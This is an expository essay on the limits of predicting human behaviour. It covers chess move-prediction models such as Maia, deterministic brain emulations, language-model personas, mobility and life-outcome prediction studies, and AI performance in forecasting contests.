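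These experiments also limit the predictor, because the researchers chose the 500 questions before they knew what the new studies would cover, and the twins could not obtain any further answers. A superintelligence that could choose its own questions, as in the traveller's case, would not have this limit. It would also gain more on some outcomes than on others. When the twins predicted how strongly people felt a lack of control, the correlation was 0.555, nearly three times the study's average, with the same people and the same 500 answers.

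## Closed worlds: games, simulations and emulated people

The digital twins had hundreds of answers from each person, but nobody had recorded most of what was happening in those people's lives when they answered the new questions. A computer game or a simulation can record everything that happens inside it. Whether a superintelligence with a complete model of such a world could predict everyone in it depends on which of three quite different things "a fully modelled virtual environment" means.

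When a living person acts in a recorded environment, such as an online chess game, the record covers the game but not the player's mind. The record could also cover the mind if the person were software, with a program in place of a brain. If the environment's inhabitants are characters played by a language model, the record may be complete without describing any real person.

### Predicting chess moves

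In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules never change. The website Lichess has published more than a billion games, with the time each move took. A player has over 30 legal moves on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), so a random guess at the next move would rarely be right.

Playing chess well is not enough to predict how people play it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested two programs that beat any human, Stockfish and Leela. Stockfish's preferred move matched the human's 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela's matched it at most 46% of the time. Chess sites weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it looks. The weakened versions made different mistakes from people, and the strongest versions were generally better at predicting the moves of even fairly weak players.

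The researchers' own model, Maia, uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but it learned from games between people, whereas Leela learns which moves lead to wins by playing against itself. For each position, training raised the probability that Maia gave to the move the person played, even if it was a blunder. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. Maia predicts the move it gives the highest probability, without looking ahead. When the researchers let it search through possible continuations, as strong chess programs do, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

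Each version was most accurate on players close to the strength it had trained on, peaking between 50.8% and 52.9%. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. A rating measures strength from past results, and someone rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about 75% of the time. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) added the previous 20 moves and the time left on the clock as inputs.

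| Moves predicted correctly, by the player's rating | Up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Above 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (best version) | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
| Maia (best version, 2020) | 51.5% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Otter (2026) | 53.9% | 56.8% | 56.8% |

(The first three rows come from the same test. Otter's row averages its results for narrower rating bands on a later set of games, so the comparison with the others is approximate.)

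The current version, Maia-3, is more accurate still. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% accuracy for Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from fast games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original. Its newest successor, described in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), beat Maia-3 by 1.34 points on a different test. Six years of better models and more data have added roughly six or seven points.

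### What a player's own games add

These models use a player's rating but not the player's identity. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a personal model of each of 400 players by training Maia further on that player's past games.

| Player's past games | Best general Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
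| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the extra training made predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns in a small sample. With 40,000 games, it added about five points. Few people have played that many games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that even 5,000 games take a typical person around 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have reached that number.

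Their own method needs only 20 games. It first trains a model on a varied set of players with long records, then finds which of them a new player most resembles and adjusts the model from there. This raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%, about the same gain as had previously taken 5,000 games. Better inference made up for having far less data, and this is the kind of improvement to expect from a superintelligence. Personal data doesn't always help this much. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.5% from training Maia-2 on the games of particular champions.

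A personal model might simply memorise someone's favourite openings. To check this, McIlroy-Young and Wang's team compared the models' accuracy on positions that had appeared in the player's training games with their accuracy on positions that had not. After 15 moves by each side, only 0.02% of positions were familiar. The models were more accurate on familiar positions, but the personal ones remained clearly more accurate than the general ones throughout the game. They had evidently learned something about how the player chooses moves that also applied to new positions.

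The team also used the personal models to identify players. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, they identified the player 98% of the time by checking which model predicted the moves best. Identifying a player is much easier than predicting their moves. Suppose a model correctly predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of everyone else's. It still gets nearly half of its own player's moves wrong, but over several thousand moves the five-point difference leaves little doubt about who was playing.

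### Why so many moves remain unpredictable

The whole position is visible on the board, but the game record leaves out what the player was thinking. Two people with the same rating may prefer different openings, and one may overlook a threat that the other sees. The same person may also play differently when the same position comes up again. A model given only the position and the rating must make the same prediction in all these cases.

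Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy on weaker players levels off at around 50% because their play is simple but inconsistent, which leaves little more for a better model to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to model. This fits their finding that a larger model improved predictions several times as much for strong players as for weak ones.

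That limit depends on what the predictor knows, though. A version of Otter without the recent moves and the clock predicted 42.3% of the moves of players rated below 1100, and the full version predicted 49.5%. Part of what had looked like inconsistency came from facts that were in the game record all along. The clock matters most when it has nearly run out. In those positions, the lead of the newest model over Maia-3 grew from 1.34 points to 4.92, and most of it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the information about time. (Maia-3 was at a disadvantage here, because its developers had left rushed moves out of its training.)

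Nobody knows how much further a better-informed predictor could get. Researchers can't easily measure the noise ceiling from ordinary games, because a player rarely sees the same middle-game position twice. They could instead give people the same positions several weeks apart, as Park's team did with survey questions. Eye movements or brain recordings might raise the ceiling, because they could show that the player had not noticed a knight, which no amount of reasoning about the board would reveal.

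A wrong prediction can still be informative. The move a person played was among Otter's five most probable moves 91% of the time. Kumar S notes that Otter predicts too few blunders, because it favours the moves people most often play, and any particular blunder is rare. A predictor that gave probabilities could show that a blunder was likely without identifying which one.

### Whole games and video games

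All these accuracies are for predicting one move at a time, and the model receives the true position before each prediction. If each prediction independently had a 57% chance of being right, the model would get ten in a row right only 0.4% of the time. Forecasts of whole games therefore have to be probabilistic, such as how often two players will choose a certain opening.

Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested such forecasts on eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen. The models learned each player's style only from games against people outside the group. They then played 10,000 games for each pair, and Hanna compared these with 1,609 real games between the eight. Hanna measured error as total variation distance, which is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

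With models of a generic elite player on both sides, the distance for openings was 0.55, and one way of personalising the models reduced it to 0.44. Because there were few real games for each pair, even perfect models would have produced distances of about 0.38 and 0.32 by chance. The excess over chance fell from about 0.17 to 0.12. The same method made no difference to forecasts of who would win, but another improved them slightly. Hanna could not tell whether the remaining error came from imperfect models of the players or from something specific to each pairing.

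The approach also extends to video games. Hanna describes a 2025 study by Omi and colleagues of chess and Rocket League, a game where players drive cars to knock a ball into a goal. They used one model for all players and represented each player's style as a short list of numbers.

High prediction accuracy in a fast game can be misleading. Suppose software reads a player's controls 60 times a second, and the player changes inputs twice a second. A rule that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right 58 times out of 60, or 97% of the time, without any information about the player's intentions. A fairer test would be predicting when the player will next change direction, or where the car will be in five seconds.

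### A person who is also a program

An emulation is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to act as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human. If someone did, the computer's memory would contain the player's mind, which is missing from the chess records.

A deterministic program always does the same thing if it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. Let s(t) be everything in its memory at step t, x(t) the input at that step, and F the program's rule:

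s(t + 1) = F(s(t), x(t))

Two copies with the same starting state and inputs must agree after one step, and so after every later step. An ordinary random-number generator doesn't change this, because its seed (starting number) is part of the copied state. If the program uses a physical source of randomness, the copy needs the same random numbers as an input. A predictor can therefore be exactly right by running a copy and seeing what it does, without any theory of the person.

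Copies of a biological brain would probably diverge within seconds. Digital copies stay identical because the computer rounds every number the same way each time. They must also add numbers in the same order, since a different order can change the last digit, and a chaotic simulation would amplify the change. The match holds only between copies of the program, so even a perfectly predictable emulation might soon behave differently from the living person it came from.

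A correct answer also has to arrive before the choice to count as a prediction. Suppose an emulated woman, Ada, has an hour to decide between one box and two in Newcomb's problem, and a copy of her starts at the same moment. If the copy runs k times as fast, the predictor's lead is:

60 × (1 − 1/k) minutes

A copy running at ten times Ada's speed produces the forecast 54 minutes before she chooses, but one running at her speed finishes only when she does, too late to be useful. Anyone who controls Ada's computer could still get the forecast in time by pausing her until the copy had finished, and she would not notice. The copy would have the same thoughts as Ada, so neither could tell from her own experience whether she was the original or the copy.

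### Computational irreducibility

A predictor wouldn't need a fast copy if there were a shortcut. For example, you can work out where a clock's hour hand will be in a million hours by dividing a million by 12. The remainder is 4, so the hand will be four hours further on. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that predicting the result takes about as much work as going through all the steps.

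In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that there are problems a computer can solve in a given number of steps that no program can solve in far fewer. Greater intelligence would not reduce the steps these problems need. But the theorem doesn't show that predicting a simulated person is one of them, and nobody knows whether it is.

Even if Ada were irreducible, a fast enough copy could still predict her. A superintelligence would just need that copy, or another calculation of about the same length. It could still predict her habits, such as what she drinks at breakfast, with a shorter calculation.

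### Sealed runs and visitors

In a sealed run, nothing enters the simulation after it starts. Ada's house, the weather and her neighbours are all part of the program, so a copy of the starting state includes everything that will influence her. Running that copy will predict her choice correctly every time.

Now suppose that Tom, a living friend, logs in after 20 minutes and advises Ada to take either one box or two. The forecast is exact for the first 20 minutes. After that it depends on Tom, who is not in the copy. The predictor can run one copy for each piece of advice:

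- If Ada takes one box in both runs, Tom's choice of advice doesn't matter and the forecast is still certain.
- If Ada follows the advice in both runs, and there is an 80% chance that Tom will recommend one box, the best forecast is one box and it will be right 80% of the time.

All the uncertainty about Ada is now uncertainty about Tom, and predicting him is as hard as predicting any living person. Even if Tom only answered 20 yes-or-no questions, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, possible conversations to run. A real conversation, in which he could say anything, would have vastly more, and the exact moment he speaks could matter too.

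The predictor could gain some time by delaying Tom's messages. If each one reached the copy first and Ada a few seconds later, a fast copy would reveal her reply before she gave it, though not what Tom would say next. With a full log of his messages, the predictor could rerun the hour exactly, but only after it had happened. If Tom passed the copy's forecast on to Ada, she could defy it, like anyone else who hears a prediction.

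### How far brain emulation has come

Researchers are still a long way from emulating Ada. The State of Brain Emulation project's *Research Report* (2025) compares progress on five animals. The table gives that report's neuron counts. Its information on wiring diagrams (maps of which neurons connect to which) comes from *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

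| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | brain scans |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | two complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | part of the visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | far from complete |

To emulate a brain, researchers need recordings of its activity as well as a wiring diagram, because the diagram doesn't show how the cells behave over time. The project counts a recording as "whole-brain" if it captures at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. No experiment has met this standard while capturing every spike, in any animal, during any behaviour. Hormones and other chemicals that change how neurons respond are even harder to record.

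The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), therefore identifies missing data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle. Data are incomplete even for the worm. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, April 2026) still proposed the worm as a test bed for "a first actual attempt" at a model built up from its molecules and cells.

Computers can already simulate whole small nervous systems and simplified brains as large as a mammal's, according to the Allen Institute. But a simulation with the right number of cells need not behave like any particular animal. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need to behave like a specific person.

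Even the maps would be expensive. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons. Better AI could greatly reduce the cost of correction, which is nearly all of the total. The ability to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and closing that gap at the same rate would take more than 80 years, though AI may speed this up too.

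### Characters played by language models

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests websites, apps and chatbots on invented users, which can be created without brain scans. It holds 8.3 billion "personas", about as many as there are people in the world, but they don't describe the world's actual population. Each persona is a record with up to 1,290 categories, such as age, English proficiency and tolerance of risk. A program generates some records at random, using statistics about which attributes occur together. Others come from real material, such as biographies and survey responses, with the names removed.

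A record produces behaviour only when a language model plays the character it describes. Li and colleagues ran 18,189 trials in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI played such characters. In a separate set of 400 trials, they checked whether characters showed a trait when their record included it and not otherwise. The characters passed in 366 trials (91.5%).

The 91.5% figure compares characters with their own descriptions, so it doesn't measure how well they match real people. The Blaze's *Harvard researchers just found out the dark truth about how to simulate* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a measure of accuracy, and warns that 85,000 out of a million simulated shoppers might answer a question about Coca-Cola inaccurately.

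Suppose a record describes a shopper as sensitive to prices, and the character refuses to buy a soda after a price rise. That counts as a success at keeping to its traits. But if half of the real people who fit this description would buy the soda anyway, a character that always refused would get a perfect score and be wrong about half of them, so keeping more closely to the description would not make it a better predictor.

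The Blaze also reports that 61% of the simulated population would still buy a 12-pack of Coca-Cola after a $2 increase. There is little reason to rely on that forecast until someone tests it by raising the price in some real shops and counting sales. Even Peng's digital twins, which were based on real people, predicted those people poorly.

Li and colleagues do not claim to have matched real behaviour. They say that plausible responses do not show that a simulator behaves like a person, and that human evaluation remains essential. Their system is meant to find problems before a product is released, and simulated users can still help with that even if they are unrealistic. If hundreds of varied characters fail to find an app's privacy settings, its designers have good reason to check the menu.

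Someone with full control of the language model could predict these characters exactly by rerunning it with the same record, inputs and random seed. This would not show whether any real shopper would do the same.

### Leaving the closed world

A small change to a closed world can make a system trained in it perform much worse. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that plays chess. It reached a rating of 2054 in fast games of ordinary chess, but only 1539 in a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start and keeps the same board, the same pieces and nearly all the rules.

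Models of human players may cope better with unfamiliar positions. For *Modeling the Centaur*, researchers had Maia and Leela play as a team, choosing at random between their suggested moves. This could lead to positions that human players rarely reach. Maia's suggestions still showed most of the human biases the researchers looked for, including a preference for advancing over retreating. But no people were playing, so the test could not show how often Maia suggested the move a person would have made.

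Chess is also a little less closed than it looks, because researchers leave out some of what players do. The tests of Maia and Maia-3 skip opening moves and moves made in a rush, and Hanna's simulated players never resign or agree to a draw. Real players do both, and they may resign because the position is hopeless or for a reason that isn't visible on the board, such as dinner being ready.

Outside a game, a predictor also no longer has a list of legal moves. It has to work out which options a person has, which of them they have thought of, and when the choice will come up. A superintelligence that had studied 40,000 of a woman's chess games might predict her next move better than her oldest friend could, but it would learn almost nothing from those games about whether she will accept a job in another city.

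## The open world: life records and forecasting contests

Her phone company would know much more about her ordinary life. Each time someone uses a mobile phone, the company records the nearest tower, and over a few months these records show where the person sleeps, works and shops. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song and colleagues (2010) analysed three months of records from 45,000 people and calculated that an ideal algorithm could correctly predict a typical person's location in the next hour up to 93% of the time.

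Other records of ordinary life have been much less useful for prediction. In a study published in 2020, 160 teams of researchers used thousands of facts about each of 4,242 families to predict which children would do well at school and which families would lose their homes. Their predictions were only slightly better than those of a model that used four facts about each family.

### From entropy to a limit on accuracy

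The 93% figure is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Someone who moved at random among 64 places would have an entropy of log₂ 64, or 6 bits an hour. But people keep returning to the same places in much the same order. Once Song and colleagues took account of how often, in what order and for how long each person visited each tower, the typical entropy fell to 0.8 bits, equivalent to a choice among 2^0.8, or about 1.74, equally likely places.

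Fano's inequality, a theorem of information theory, converts entropy into a limit on accuracy. If a person with entropy S moves among N places, nobody can be right about their location more often than the P that solves:

S = H(P) + (1 − P) × log₂(N − 1)

H(P) is −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P), the uncertainty about whether the predictor's best guess is right this time. The last term is the uncertainty about where the person is when the guess is wrong, if all the other places are equally likely. With 64 places and P = 0.93, the two terms are about 0.37 and 0.42 bits, or roughly 0.8 in total. A predictor that was right 99% of the time would leave at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty, so no predictor can be that accurate for someone whose movements have 0.8 bits of uncertainty.

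The best real predictor may fall well short of this limit. Suppose someone's history makes their location certain in one hour out of five and narrows it to two equally likely places in the other four. Their average entropy is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 bits, so with 64 places the formula again gives 93%. But nobody could be right more than 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of the time. The gap arises because the method replaces the true pattern of probabilities with a simpler one, as the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) explains.

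Song and colleagues also tested a simple rule that predicts, for each hour of the week, the tower where the person has most often been at that hour. It was right about 70% of the time on average and about 90% at night, with dips around lunchtime and early evening. The 70% figure is slightly inflated because the researchers picked each person's usual tower from the same three months of data on which they tested the rule. By the 93% measure, people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

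The entropy is hard to measure. A typical user made no calls in about 70% of the hours, so the researchers had to extrapolate from the rest. They also used a technique related to file compression, in which a more repetitive record shrinks further. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) reports that this technique needs very long records and usually overestimates the entropy of short ones, which makes the limit on accuracy too low. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) reports that the usual calculation also ignores correlations over long periods. If someone visits their parents every sixth Sunday, three months of data contain only about two visits, too few to establish the pattern.

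The 93% limit also applies only to predictions made from past locations alone. A superintelligence that could read the person's calendar might do better.

### The size of the area and the time step

Each tower in the study covered about 3 km² on average, the area of a circle with a radius of about a kilometre. A forecast could therefore count as correct whether the person was at home, at a neighbour's or in the local supermarket. Smaller areas would make the task harder, and it would be easy to predict which country almost anyone is in.

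The time step matters just as much, as it does when predicting a player's controls in a fast video game. If a man moves three times a day, always predicting "the same place as last time" is right 87.5% of the time with hourly forecasts and 99% with forecasts every five minutes. If the predictor instead has to name his next destination each time he moves, this rule is never right.

This probably explains part of a much lower figure in *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021), which applied Fano's inequality to three datasets. The limit was typically about 50% for users of Weeplaces, a service that collected "check-ins" at places they visited. People check in when they arrive somewhere, so the data leave out the easily predicted hours when they stay where they are.

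New places are another obstacle. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, a study of more than 400 people with precise location data, found that first visits and places people visited only once are key limits on how accurately their movements can be predicted. A predictor that knows only where someone has been can't name a place they have never visited, though it may still forecast that they are about to go somewhere new.

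### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe a prediction contest in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They used data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Outside researchers had not yet seen the data on the children at age 15, so they could be asked to predict it.

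Teams received 12,942 variables about each family, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. These came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children, and from tests and home visits. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. They saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest.

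The score was R², which compares a model with the rule of predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's squared error ÷ squared error of always predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, these scores make the improvement look larger than it was. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it was about 2.5% smaller.

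A simple benchmark predicted almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The other 12,938 variables improved the predictions very little.

The teams used many different techniques, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them barely improved accuracy. The teams also tended to fail on the same families, mostly those with unusual outcomes, such as very low grades or an eviction. These shared failures are less informative than they seem, because forecasts based on little information stay near the average and so miss unusual outcomes.

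The teams failed partly because they had too few cases. They could learn from the outcomes of only about 2,100 families and had six times as many variables as families, so many patterns in the data were due to chance. To protect privacy, the organisers had also removed all genetic and geographic information, including where each family lived. And the records didn't cover the six years between the last interview and the outcomes, during which parents could separate, fall ill or move.

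We can't determine from the contest alone how much each cause contributed. The teams' agreement suggests that cleverer analysis of the same data would not have helped much, but they all used 2017 methods and learned from the same families. A superintelligence could also use what it knew about families outside the study.

### Where the errors come from

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Matthew Salganik, reported in-depth interviews with 40 families from the study. They divided prediction error into two parts. The first, "learning error", arises when a model has not found the best forecast that the data allow, and more cases or better methods can reduce it. The second is irreducible, with some of it coming from things the survey did not ask about or measured badly, and some from events after the last interview.

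They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large data sets. Interviews are good for finding facts that a survey missed, but they can make those facts look more useful for prediction than they would have been. Once a child has failed at school, a parent can usually name a cause, such as a divorce. A forecaster who had known about the divorce in advance would also have needed to know how this child would react to it, since many children with divorced parents do well.

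Government registers can make up for the shortage of cases. In 2023, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues published life2vec, a Danish model that learned from the records of about six million people. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, jobs and changes of address, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. In one test, the researchers gave it the records of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within the next four years. It correctly predicted whether a person would survive in about 78% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

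That is an achievement, but far fewer than half of middle-aged people die within four years. Suppose that 1% do, and that the model is right about 78% of both groups. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 78 of the 100 who will die, along with 2,178 who will survive. Only about 3.5% of the people it flagged would die, which is still three and a half times the base rate. The model had millions of lives to learn from, so a shortage of cases is unlikely to explain most of these errors. Registers contain little about how people eat or drive, and they can't include accidents that haven't happened yet.

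A Dutch contest called PreFer went further in separating the causes. Entrants used data up to 2020 to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset came from a survey of a few thousand people, which asked whether they wanted children, and the other came from registers covering the whole population. The survey has too few cases, the registers don't record people's intentions, and neither can include later events that might affect the outcome, such as a break-up in 2022.

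Language models offer a way to use both kinds of information. In 2025, Mark Verhagen, Salganik and colleagues proposed turning Dutch administrative records into a written "book of life" about each person for a language model to read. This could reduce learning error, because the model has already learned a great deal about how lives usually go, but it can't restore facts that nobody entered in the register.

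### Why locations are easier to predict than lives

Some of the contrast between 93% and an R² of 0.05 comes from the scoring, because R² measures improvement over always predicting the average. If 6% of families suffer an eviction, always predicting "no eviction" is right 94% of the time but has an R² of zero or below. Much of the accuracy in predicting locations likewise comes from how often people are at home.

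There is still a real difference, mainly because of repetition. Three months contain about 2,200 hours, so even with 70% of them missing, the phone records show where a person was for more than 600. A predictor can learn a person's habits from that record. But each child turns 15 only once, so a predictor has to rely on how things turned out for other children who seem similar.

The forecasts also differ greatly in how far ahead they reach. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an unforeseeable event that decides the outcome, whatever the earlier records showed. The chance of going six years without one is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Such an event is very unlikely in the next hour.

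Finally, several of the six outcomes depend heavily on other people's choices. A landlord decides whether to start an eviction, and an employer decides whom to lay off. A perfect model of a mother would not predict her layoff if it depended on a sales meeting in another city. Her trip to work tomorrow depends much more on her own routine. A decision to have a child falls in between, because it usually involves one other person, whom the predictor could also study.

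### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests test predictions about events rather than about particular people. According to Metaculus, a website that runs such contests, typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. Many of these events result from the combined choices of thousands of people, so the contests are better evidence of how predictable aggregate behaviour is than of how predictable individuals are.

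A few forecasting questions do depend largely on one person. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes a question about the Pope's travels, for which Preseen's system followed Vatican newsletters for news of his schedule. This is a sensible way to forecast what a Pope will do, but it wouldn't work for most people because they don't publish their plans.

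In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months.

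*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a stricter comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters answered the same questions as a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
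| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that then happened, a bot that gave it 57% would score about −20 on that question, and one that gave it 69.8% would score about −0.26. The summer gap is much too small to show that the professionals were better. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals did better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten beat every bot.

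ForecastBench, a separate test by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a similar result in July. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier contests. The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from those.

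Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this finding in *Not So Fast*. In its work for clients, it had not found language models to be as good as superforecasters, although it admits that its sample is small. It also argues that an AI that relies on market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does. Its claim that Metaculus's professionals have led in every contest "by a large margin" no longer holds for 2026.

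In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. The bots' tie with a team of professionals is consistent with this prediction. But the bots closed almost all of a 20-point gap in about a year, so the prediction now looks much less safe.

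A co-founder of Preseen used AI tools to help turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case picked from a very large number of traders, and some of it may be luck.

### What the contests leave out

Much of the AIs' advantage comes from finding and using information that is already on record. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's files. Such research helps with public facts that are tedious to find, but a private person's reasons for leaving a job are often not written down anywhere.

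The contests also mostly test forecasts of what will happen, and seldom of what would happen if someone acted differently. Predicting how a person would respond to an offer requires the second kind of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on them. Experts at the institute thought AIs had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now testing AIs on a strategy game, Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a real election or marriage.

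Forecasters have also done badly on AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One miss at 5% is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but they have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start with how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which works poorly when the future is unlike the past.

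### How much room there is above human forecasters

If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, a superintelligence would predict events only slightly better than they do. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the case for this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will far exceed people in many fields, but argue that processing more information helps less as forecasts reach further ahead. Uncertainty accumulates, partly because of chaos and partly because many hard-to-predict people affect one another, until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb. Skill helps most with questions that are hard but still possible to answer.

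Weather forecasting fits this description well. Barak and Edelman's evidence about human decisions is weaker. In Swedish army tests of cognitive ability, men who later ran large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. They reason that if processing information were the key to long-term decisions, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% in cognitive ability. But companies choose their leaders for many other qualities, and the scores don't measure abilities far beyond the human range.

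Skill can also extend how far ahead human forecasters predict reliably. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably at 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did at 60. Ordinary forecasters' performance at 300 days was therefore well short of what was possible.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that a superintelligence would be very good at manipulating people. They point out that being cleverer doesn't much help an adult get a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. They may be right about persuasion, but their examples don't count against prediction, because both refusals are easy to foresee.

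In August 2026, Daniel Reeves and the blogger Scott Alexander had a more numerical version of the dispute. Reeves had co-written a 2010 study in which prediction markets were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for American football and 6% more accurate for box office takings. He suggested the simple models might already be close to the best possible. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable, for example by capping what teams can spend on players.

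The Brier scores support Alexander's claim that sport is unusual. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, and lower is better. The markets in the football study scored 0.21, while Metaculus's professionals score 0.12 on their questions, which are mostly about geopolitics. A calibrated forecaster would score 0.12 by always saying either 86% or 14%, and 0.21 by always saying either 70% or 30%.

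Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AIs will go far beyond the best humans. To estimate how far, he used the sizes of three earlier advances. He then imagined a prediction market that gives an event a 50% chance, and asked what probability a better AI would give, on average, if the event was going to happen.

| Size of the advance over the best humans | AI's average forecast |
|---|---|
| As large as that of prediction markets over simple statistical models | 54% |
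| As large as that of the forecasting team Samotsvety over earlier professionals | 56% |
| As large as that of chess programs over human champions | 62% |

These calculations are rough, as Alexander says, and the chess comparison is the most doubtful. A chess program can practise against itself millions of times, and the game involves no chance or hidden information. Even so, the figures illustrate how a forecaster could be far better than humans without being nearly certain about every event.

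In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the researcher Kaj Sotala accepts that unpredictability limits what intelligence can do, but argues that this gives no reason to think humans are close to the limit. The recent tie between bots and professionals could mean either that both have nearly reached the limit or that the bots are on their way to overtaking the professionals. Scores from the next few years should help show which.

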